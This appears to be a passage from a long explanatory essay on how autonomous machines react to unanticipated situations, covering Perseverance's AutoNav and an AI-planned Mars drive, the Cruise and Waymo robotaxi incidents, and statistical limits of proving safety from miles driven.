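The one drive that ended for lack of a safe path came at the end of a three-sol plan. The route ran between two craters whose rims operators had marked as keep-out zones. After 470 metres without a position fix from Earth, the uncertainty in the rover's position was too large for it to guarantee staying out of both zones, so it stopped. The planners had expected this. They worked out the rover's position from new pictures, and it drove through the gap.

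This was a favourable test, because the planners had chosen the terrain. The direct route to the delta was only 2.4 km, but it crossed a field of sand ripples and rocky outcrops, where they expected the rover to drive less than 50 metres on many sols. They chose a route twice as long to stay on ground that suited AutoNav, much as the maker of a driverless car might keep it within its operational design domain. The result confirms that they could predict where AutoNav would work well, but it cannot confirm the 69.9% success rate, which is for complex terrain.

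*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma et al., 2026) reports that for two months in the spring of 2024 the rover could not use AutoNav at all, because the slopes were steeper than 16 degrees, the rocks were too dense, or both. The 16-degree limit had been adequate for nearly all of the crater floor but not for the climb to the rim. Engineers studied higher limits in randomised simulations before changing the setting, and they also revised the flight software. When the new version went into use in August 2025, they kept some features switched off because JPL had taken motors from its full-size replica of the rover for endurance tests, and the replica could not complete the driving tests in time.

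The share of Perseverance's driving that was autonomous depends on the definition. NASA usually puts it at more than 90%. Maimone and colleagues report that by 11 December 2025 the rover had chosen its own way around obstacles for 31.9 km, or 75% of the total distance, and had followed a path sent from Earth for another 23%. NASA's figure probably includes drives on which the software assessed the ground but people chose the path. A technical paper quoted by IFLScience supports this reading, because it says that about 90% of the first 32.1 km was driven using the software "to evaluate the terrain".

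### What the height map leaves out

The most instructive stops were caused by wheel slip rather than rocks. In the autumn of 2024 the rover began climbing the crater rim by a slope called Summerland Trail. Planners had judged the slope easy because it was only moderately steep and looked bland, like ground that both rovers had crossed before. But the soil was much looser than they expected, and drive after drive ended because the wheels slipped too much. The rover eventually got up by moving to a side of the hill where rocks showed through, sometimes driving backwards or across the slope. At another site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94%, so the rover advanced less than 6 cm for every metre its wheels turned, and the science team gave up on the site and went elsewhere.

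AutoNav assesses terrain by its shape. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that a geometrically safe slope can still be poor to drive on because of wheel slip or soft soil. AutoNav cannot distinguish a firm slope from a loose one of the same shape using the height map alone, just as the block-stacking robot could not detect syrup on its gripper. The paper proposes supplementing the geometric check with a system trained on the rover's experience, which would supply the missing information.

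Perseverance got through because it had a second safeguard. It compares successive pictures of the ground to measure how far it has actually moved, a technique called visual odometry, and stops if it has slipped beyond a set limit. This rule is a command-reaction requirement, and it works whether the cause is sand, gravel or something no one anticipated.

Visual odometry also depends on an assumption about the environment, that the ground has features to track. It succeeds 99.83% of the time, but one 75-metre stretch near the top of the rim was so featureless that it failed 34 times there, which was 42% of all its failures in the mission. The rover stopped early on two sols although nothing was wrong with the ground. For the next drive, operators switched off the usual response to a failure and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. They could justify this because the ground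 was firm and the rover is designed to free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward.

### Why stopping works on Mars

"If no path passes the check, stop and call Earth" is also a command-reaction requirement. Its great advantage is that engineers don't need to know why the rover is stuck. It assumes an environment where staying put does no harm, and on Mars this is nearly always true. The rover runs on nuclear power, so it doesn't need to reach sunlight. It stands on ground it has already checked, no other vehicle will run into it, and waiting usually causes only delay. The same rule would be useless for a lander in mid-descent, dangerous for a car in a fast lane or an undersea vehicle in a strong current, and risky for a rover that had to reach shelter before its battery ran down.

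Perseverance also has to stop soon enough, which is easy at its top speed of 4.2 cm per second. Using the formula for the cliff robot and the deceleration assumed there for loose ground, 0.5 m/s², its braking distance is less than 2 mm. Even a full second's delay would add only about 4 cm. At 15 metres per second, an ordinary speed for a car in town, the same deceleration gives a braking distance of 225 metres. AutoNav looks only about 15 metres ahead, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025). A faster vehicle would need to predict much more of its surroundings from much further away.

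The third advantage is satellite imagery, which has a resolution of 30 to 60 cm and lets planners estimate rock cover, avoid the worst areas and mark keep-out zones. Since February 2026 the rover has also been able to match its own pictures to an orbital map and correct its position estimate, which should prevent stops like the one between the two craters. Planners still cannot tell from orbital data how well soil will hold a wheel, as Summerland Trail showed.

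Such maps may not exist elsewhere in the Solar System. *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of NASA's success on Mars to a series of 22 missions, each building on earlier findings. It argues that this approach would take centuries in the outer Solar System, where a single journey can last ten years. Even the asteroid Bennu, which is nearer, turned out to be so rocky that engineers replaced the navigation method they had planned for touching down on it. For an unvisited moon, nobody would know which rock densities to put into the simulator, so a success rate of 70% or 99% would mean little. Some engineers therefore propose testing a spacecraft's abilities after it arrives.

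### Two drives planned by a generative AI model

People normally choose the waypoints that AutoNav drives between. For the drives of 8 and 10 December 2025, JPL gave this job to Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, which can interpret images as well as text. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the models used orbital pictures and slope data to identify bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route with waypoints. Before sending the commands to Mars, engineers ran them through a digital twin, a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

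The models planned the route in place of human planners, but the rover's onboard software still chose the path from one waypoint to the next. JPL's animation of the second drive shows the paths the rover was evaluating as black lines in front of it.

Engineers can check a planned route without verifying the route planner itself, which would require showing that it produces a safe route for every terrain it might receive. They have to show only that one route is safe on one piece of ground, using a map and a known starting point. They don't need to know how the model arrived at the route, and if they have doubts they can reject it and draw another.

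Abcouwer and colleagues had already applied the idea to the rover's own software. They trained a neural network to predict which places ACE would reject, and it was right 95.3% of the time on height maps it had not trained on. The network only helped to rank the paths, and ACE still checked them, so a bad suggestion would only waste time as long as ACE rejected it. An error rate of nearly 5% would be unacceptable if the network were the safety check. On complex terrain, 20.0% of planning cycles had needed so many checks that the rover might have to pause. With the network, that share fell to 7.1%, without any safety violations.

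The December drives had the same protection, within limits. JPL describes the digital-twin check as ensuring that the commands were fully compatible with the flight software, and such a check can catch a wrong command more easily than a wrong assumption about the soil. Two successful drives are also little evidence of how often the models would choose a bad route. On a slope like Summerland Trail, which experienced planners had judged easy, a model could make the same mistake from the same kind of pictures, and the simulation might well fail to reveal it. The rover would then have to detect the loose soil itself and stop.

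## Robotaxis: sensible reactions in situations nobody had specified

Perseverance can stop whenever its software finds no safe path, because nothing on Mars will run into it. A robotaxi, which carries passengers without a driver, also needs a reaction for situations its software cannot handle. But if it stops in the road, it holds up everyone behind it, including ambulances, and another vehicle may hit it.

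Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state the car should reach. SAE, the engineering society that publishes the industry's standard vocabulary, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) warns in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the risk need not be minimal, despite the name. The car may stop in its lane or pull over first, and either can be the wrong choice.

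### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran robotaxis in San Francisco. After the worst accident in its history, it commissioned two investigations. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Cruise (2024) filed the Quinn Emanuel report with California's Public Utilities Commission. Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from both reports. He recommends assuming that they present the events as favourably as possible, since Cruise was trying to regain public trust.

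At 9:29 that evening, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h), and its driver fled. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

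| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The woman enters the car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead; immediate braking would have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
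| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 | The software responds to wheel slip by slowing the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which Cruise filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes how Cruise designed its cars to react after a collision. The software chose between pulling over and staying put, depending on who else was involved, which part of the car took the impact and how severe the collision seemed. Pulling over makes sense when two cars have scraped each other's sides, because leaving them in a traffic lane risks a second crash. Koopman suspects that public criticism of earlier incidents, when stranded robotaxis blocked streets, also encouraged Cruise to keep its cars moving.

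The software chose the wrong response because it had lost track of the woman. Just before the impact, she was so close that the car's body hid much of her from its laser sensors. The software last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the car hit her, and afterwards detected only that something occupied the road. Because its estimate of her position was poor, it classified the frontal collision as a side impact. An error in the car's estimated location also contributed, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. A left-side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

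The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). She survived with severe injuries. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the accident resembles the loss of Schiaparelli, in which the machine also carried out its specified reaction based on a false estimate. The environment assumption was that the software would record the type of impact correctly. Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

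The car could have dragged the woman for up to 100 feet (30 metres). It stopped earlier because her legs made a wheel slip, and Cruise's software reacted to any loss of accurate control by slowing down and stopping. Like Perseverance's limit on wheel slip, this reaction did not depend on the cause.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and updated the part that detects collisions. It said the car would have stayed where it was with the update. The notice does not describe the new logic, but it defines the problem narrowly, as a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, which suggests that the update added a case to the existing rule. Koopman goes further and proposes that after a collision no car should move until the position of every person nearby is certain, including anyone underneath, and that a short wait for remote staff is justified. In this crash the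 wait would have been a few seconds.

Cruise never got to test its repair properly in service. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, accusing it of failing to disclose the dragging, and NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) records that Cruise had since stopped operating.

A later crash gives some idea of how Koopman's alternative works. In January 2026 a car from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US government's transport accident investigator, the car braked and stopped in its lane. A remote agent called the emergency services and then directed the car to the kerb. This was an easier case than Cruise's because the child had minor injuries and had already walked to the side of the road.

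### Seven thousand dark traffic signals

Waiting for a person to look can also cause problems, as became clear on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had specified a reaction to a dark traffic signal. Its cars treat the junction as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and then takes a turn. If the software cannot establish that it is safe to go, the car may first request confirmation from remote staff.

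Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited in already jammed streets. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the road with hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to park.

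Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 40 a minute. If 30 requests arrive each minute, hardly anyone waits, but if 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request waits five minutes for an answer.

An engineer who tested one car at one dark signal would have found nothing wrong, because the missing situation was many signals going dark across the city at once. Signals normally go dark a few at a time, and the procedure relied on people being able to answer requests as fast as they arrived. Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when it was first deploying its cars, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

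Waymo's main fix was to send the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This gives the cars one less reason to ask for help, but anything else that confuses hundreds of them at once could still overwhelm the staff. A more general solution would be to let a car proceed by itself whenever an answer takes too long. The car would then be moving in an uncertain situation before anyone had looked, as Cruise's did.

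### Three ways to pass a school bus

All American states require drivers to halt for a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. Waymo had specified this reaction for its cars, as well as a second one, to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the two reactions caused no trouble together until a software release dated 20 August 2025.

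The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a robotaxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The robotaxi then drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its sign out. Stopping for a school bus and clearing the way for a priority vehicle would each have passed a test on its own, but the update to the predictions, a separate part of the software, brought these two existing reactions into conflict. Cancro described the same difficulty with spacecraft fault rules, whose effects depended on which other rules were active.

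To repair the fault, Waymo added a rule that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over making way for anyone. The company installed it in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, along with other, unspecified improvements. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

The violations continued after the repair. The school district in Austin, Texas, told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars away while children were getting on and off buses, and said that Waymo refused.

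On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a school bus, this time because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and sent a query to its remote staff about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop signs. The designed reaction was again to stop and query staff, and it made no provision for a wrong answer.

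Waymo gave a third explanation for an earlier incident in Atlanta. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, the company said its car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign were not visible. The law's requirement is close to a prohibition (do not pass a school bus while it is signalling), and it is easy to test with a camera on the bus. But a car can break it because the sign is hidden, priorities conflict or a person in Michigan makes a mistake, and fixing one of these causes does not fix the others.

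### Freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reported that its managers expected unusual situations there to differ from those in cities, and that an engineering director mentioned construction and police activity. Within a year, Waymo's cars had mishandled both. The company had anticipated the right categories of situation but could not list every form they would take.

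The specified reaction to a closed lane or ramp is to stay out of it. In April 2026, cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp. In May, cars near San Francisco drove between the cones into lanes where people were working. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. The situations missing from the specification were therefore closures the software didn't recognise and closures that competed with another hazard.

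| Dates in 2026 | Reported entries into closed areas | Waymo's most recent countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | None specific to these events |
| 18 May | 7 | Better information about closures and response to them |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | June's software recall |
| 9 November | 3 | Limits on where cars might meet closures, set on 6 November |

The June recall contained the most general repair in these cases. Besides improving recognition and changing priorities, it made the car slow down whenever the software detected a possible construction zone, rather than only a confirmed one. Even so, Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) counts 11 further entries from October onwards. Three of them came only three days after Waymo had restricted its cars' operation to reduce their exposure to closures, a measure that protects cars only from closures the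 company can predict.

The other failure involved a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back from a hazard ahead. On 6 November a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past one. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan recalls being puzzled by his first traffic break after moving to California. He had no rule for traffic breaks, but he understood what police cars are usually trying to do, so he inferred that officers swerving about with their lights on did not want to be passed, and he slowed down and stayed behind them.

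California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. The company then suspended its freeway service in other states, though its cars kept operating on ordinary streets. When it filed another recall later that month, it was still developing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. For now, the repair is a smaller operational design domain, which changes K but not the software's abilities.

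The usual fallbacks, braking and asking for help, are less useful at freeway speeds. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* points out that in slow city traffic, braking is often enough to get a car out of a confusing situation. A car braking at 6 m/s², a firm stop on a dry road, needs about 6 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 64 metres from 100 km/h, and everyone behind it has to stop too. If the car asks for help and the answer takes ten seconds, it will travel 278 metres at 100 km/h while it waits.

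Slowing down without stopping can be just as bad. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that on faster roads the cars might slow but not stop for such water. Waymo does not explain the design there, though a reluctance to stop in fast traffic would be understandable. The unspecified situation was water too deep for slowing down to be enough. As an interim fix, Waymo kept its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. According to CBS News, it still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

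### Remembering what is out of sight

One of Waymo's repairs in 2026 comes closer to a general ability. It concerns a weakness that had also contributed to the Cruise crash. In May, a Waymo car reached a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, the car stopped correctly at an officer's signal, but passing traffic then hid the officer from view. When the junction looked clear, the car moved off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind an obstruction.

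The car was supposed to obey the officer's signal, but nobody had made sure that it would keep doing so once its sensors lost sight of the officer. Cruise's software had made a similar error in San Francisco when it stopped tracking the woman as a pedestrian, although she could only be very close by. In both cases, the car needed to use what it had observed earlier to choose the right action. The block-stacking programs of the 1980s had the same limitation if they chose each action from current sensor readings alone.

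Waymo finished installing its repair on 6 November 2026. A car that keeps obeying an officer when a lorry, a bus or a crowd blocks its view can cope with many junctions that nobody has described. However, the published accounts concern hand signals and don't indicate whether the software now keeps better track of hidden pedestrians or road signs.

Waymo also doesn't usually disclose in its notices whether its engineers wrote an explicit rule or retrained a neural network. Koopman, quoted by Clubic from an interview with The Verge, believes the company has moved towards software that learns to drive from examples. He thinks such software can make mistakes when something familiar, such as a gap between two cones, appears in an unusual context. If he is right, adding examples of closed lanes may have the same weakness as adding rules about them, because the next closure may differ from the examples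 in an important way.

### The comparison with human drivers

People also meet situations that nobody taught them to handle, and they often handle them badly. When the Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin on 12 January, five other vehicles did too, four of them while the Waymo car was stopped. In San Francisco, a human driver struck the pedestrian first and fled. Independent analyses support the claim that Waymo's overall crash rate is lower than that of human drivers, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). A list of robotaxi failures therefore doesn't show that people would have done better over the same miles.

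Robotaxi companies have a further advantage, because they can correct every car after one makes a mistake. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck, minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle, and both cars' software wrongly predicted how it would move. CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024) reports that Waymo had updated its entire fleet by early January. The school bus repair reached more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers.

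The same two cases also show the disadvantage of shared software. The second car hit the pickup because it had the same fault as the first, whereas a second human driver might have judged the angle correctly. The release that made cars drive past school buses spread through the fleet as efficiently as the repair did. Shared software can spread a correction only after engineers have found the right one, so it matters whether the faults came back.

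On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether Waymo's 2025 repair for school bus violations had been adequate, because most of the reported incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also quotes Waymo as saying that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays and a citation requires a camera or a witness. Waymo had already said in December 2025 that its cars had become better than human drivers around school buses, but its statement to KSAT, reported in *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), gave no figures.

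The freeway record is worse. Waymo's notices list 13 entries into closed areas in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, before the June recall, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, after it. The software may still have improved. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis* reports that Waymo enlarged its California service area in August, and the notices do not give the number of freeway miles or closures the cars encountered, so the rate per closure may have fallen a good deal. But closed lanes are a routine part of freeway driving, and after three rounds of countermeasures Waymo resorted to keeping its cars off freeways.

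## Proving safety by miles driven: what testing can and cannot show

Unlike a list of failures, a crash rate lets engineers compare robotaxis with human drivers. It also lets them assess safety without specifying or testing every reaction. They can let the car drive and count the bad results, regardless of how the software chose its actions. This directly tests a mission-level requirement such as "kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do", though the drawback is the distance the car has to cover.

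### The rule of three

Suppose a car causes deaths at an average rate of r per mile, and every mile carries the same small, independent risk. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

The tester wants n to be so large that a car with a death rate of r or worse would get through without a death at most 5% of the time. A car that does get through has then shown, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below r. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives

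n = ln 20 / r ≈ 3/r

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied it to the US road death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

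One death during the test raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 578 million. Many good cars would also fail the test. A car that is 20% safer than human drivers has only a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one that is ten times safer still has a 26% chance of failing. To recognise a car that is good but not perfect, testers need a test that allows for some deaths and compares the rates, which takes much longer.

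| What the driving should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if it matches the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if the car is really 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

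The last row assumes a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For a car only 5% better than human drivers, the figure for deaths rises to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test driving alone to show, before a car's release, that it would kill fewer people.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list reply by a co-author of a paper from City, University of London, objects that nobody puts a car on the road knowing only its mileage. Its developers have already taken many precautions, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to their earlier confidence. As an invented example, suppose the car's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or twice the human rate, and it then drives 100 million miles without a death. Engineers who were 90% sure of the lower rate beforehand can now be almost 99% sure, while those who were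 50% sure can be only 89% sure. The conclusion therefore depends on the strength of the earlier evidence as well as the miles driven. The reply accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### A failure target of one in a billion

Aircraft engineers had already faced a more severe form of the same obstacle. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software does not wear out, so it handles each input either correctly or incorrectly from the start. Its failures look random because its surroundings supply the inputs in an unpredictable order.

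A system that just meets this target runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. With 10,000 copies running together, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. By comparison, driving 275 million miles at 25 mph takes only 11 million hours.

Some engineers hoped to shorten the test with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program's chance of failing on an input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. For a flight program that reads ten inputs a second, the target is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years, because the common bugs appear early and each later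 one takes longer to find. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that scientific evidence can justify only fairly modest claims about software reliability.

This argument applies less to robotaxi companies because their target is lower and their fleets are large. Butler and Finelli thought that projects could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of a system. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week, so it could cover 275 million in about 16 months. But the cars drive those miles while carrying passengers, so the evidence arrives after the company has decided to put them on the road. Waymo bases that decision on a safety case and later uses the crash record to check whether the safety case was sound.

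### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes on ordinary streets with those of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. It takes its own crash data from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and the human data from police records and official traffic estimates. It then adjusts the human figures to match the districts where its cars drive most. This matters because crash rates differ by location. The adjusted human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

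Across all its cities, Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. That is 82% lower, or about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had 1,023 over the same distance. Both rates include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

Unreported crashes are a weak point in the method. Human drivers don't report some injury crashes to police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate using a federal estimate that 32% go unreported. The true share in these cities may differ, but even if human drivers reported every injury crash, their rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

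The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, using federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin they had 4% more, though the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, but the mix cannot show how often crashes happen.

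The comparison group is everyone on the road, including drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars. Koopman points out in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that new cars like Waymo's are much safer than the average American car, which is 12 years old. But car age seems to explain little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than the newest human-driven vehicles. Sober, attentive drivers would be harder to outperform, but nobody has compared Waymo's crash rate with theirs because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

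The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. Where Waymo's software seemed to be at fault, the car had usually stopped in a bad place or for too long.

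These results show that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people on city streets. They do not measure whether the cars obey traffic laws or keep out of the way of ambulances, because a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone is not counted. They also leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven too few miles for a comparison.

### What the record shows about deaths

At the rate used by Kalra and Paddock, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. The chance of no deaths at that rate would have been 5.2%, so even a record with none would have fallen just short of 95% confidence.

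People have died in at least two crashes that involved a Waymo car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo and fell into the path of another car. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes the other fatal crash, in January 2025, when a Tesla travelling at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco. It killed someone in one of the cars, which then bumped an empty Waymo. Neither account suggests that Waymo's software caused the death, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include both. It must also count every human-driven vehicle involved in a fatal crash, which makes the human rate higher than 1.09.

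Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful result on deaths alone. It combines deaths with serious injuries and reports 95% fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had, about 3 instead of 58. This is strong evidence about severe crashes as a group. It would show how much the cars reduce deaths only if they reduced deaths and serious injuries in about the same proportion, which is plausible but unproven.

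Such small numbers can also make a self-driving system look more dangerous than it is. In a 2026 report, Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans concluded that Waymo's rate of fatal and serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire drivers. According to Miller, the crash caused by the speeding Tesla makes up a third of the statistical case. If that means the case rests on three crashes, the true ratio could be anywhere between about 0.3 and 4.4 because of chance alone.

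### The same conditions and the same software

All of these calculations assume that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later. Someone on a mailing list calculated that a million miles would be enough to test for ordinary crashes. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, added the condition that the cars must drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers.

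The reason is that a crash rate is an average. If a share p₁ of the miles has one kind of condition, with a failure rate of r₁, a share p₂ has another, and so on, the test measures only the total:

r = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …

Suppose a car fails once in a million miles on clear roads and once in 10,000 miles on snow. In a city without snow, testers will measure one failure per million miles, however long they drive. If the company then moves to a city where 5% of the miles are snowy, the rate rises to about six per million, even though the software has not changed and the first measurement was correct. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison has much snow. In Jackson and Zave's terms, Waymo's mileage is evidence that S achieves R under the K of those cities.

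A company can test whether its safety results carry over by measuring again in each new place. Waymo's results for Atlanta, which it added in June 2026, are encouraging. In 5.4 million miles there, its cars had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, nearly the same reduction as elsewhere. They also had no serious-injury crashes, but this is weak evidence because human drivers would average about 1.2 over the same distance and have a 30% chance of having none.

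Insurers face this problem because they have to set a price before the cars arrive. Jang uses a standard actuarial method that combines a city's own record with the average for all cities, and gives the city's record more weight as its evidence accumulates. For four cities, with 648 crashes in about 116 million miles, the weight on a city's own record was only 0.12 to 0.46. Using the other cities' records improved the predictions, so experience carries over between cities to some extent. Jang also built a measure of how similar two cities are for a driverless car, but estimates that showing whether it helps would take data from about 12 cities.

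Software updates break the assumption that the system stays the same. A new release can change every car's behaviour within days, whereas a human population changes its driving habits slowly. A strict tester would restart the count with each release, and Waymo would then have to leave its software unchanged for 16 months to reach 275 million miles. Waymo instead combines the miles from all its releases. It argues that researchers also combine different manufacturers' systems when they assess automatic braking, and that separating the miles by release would leave too few for each one.

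Driving data can reveal a doubling of injury crashes within weeks. At Waymo's current injury crash rate, 4 million miles a week should produce about 11 such crashes in four weeks. If a software release doubled that rate, there would be about 21, enough to raise an alarm. But a release that doubled the number of deaths could go unnoticed for years.

On a first visit to another world, engineers have no earlier miles to draw on. To show with 95% confidence that a lander succeeds at least 99% of the time, they would need 299 successful landings in a row, and a mission lands only once. They can simulate thousands of landings, but each one is sampled from K, the engineers' own assumptions about the environment.

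### The chance that the next situation is new

Engineers can sometimes estimate how much of the world their tests have missed. The method comes from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is that

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ n₁/N

where N is the number of observations so far and n₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

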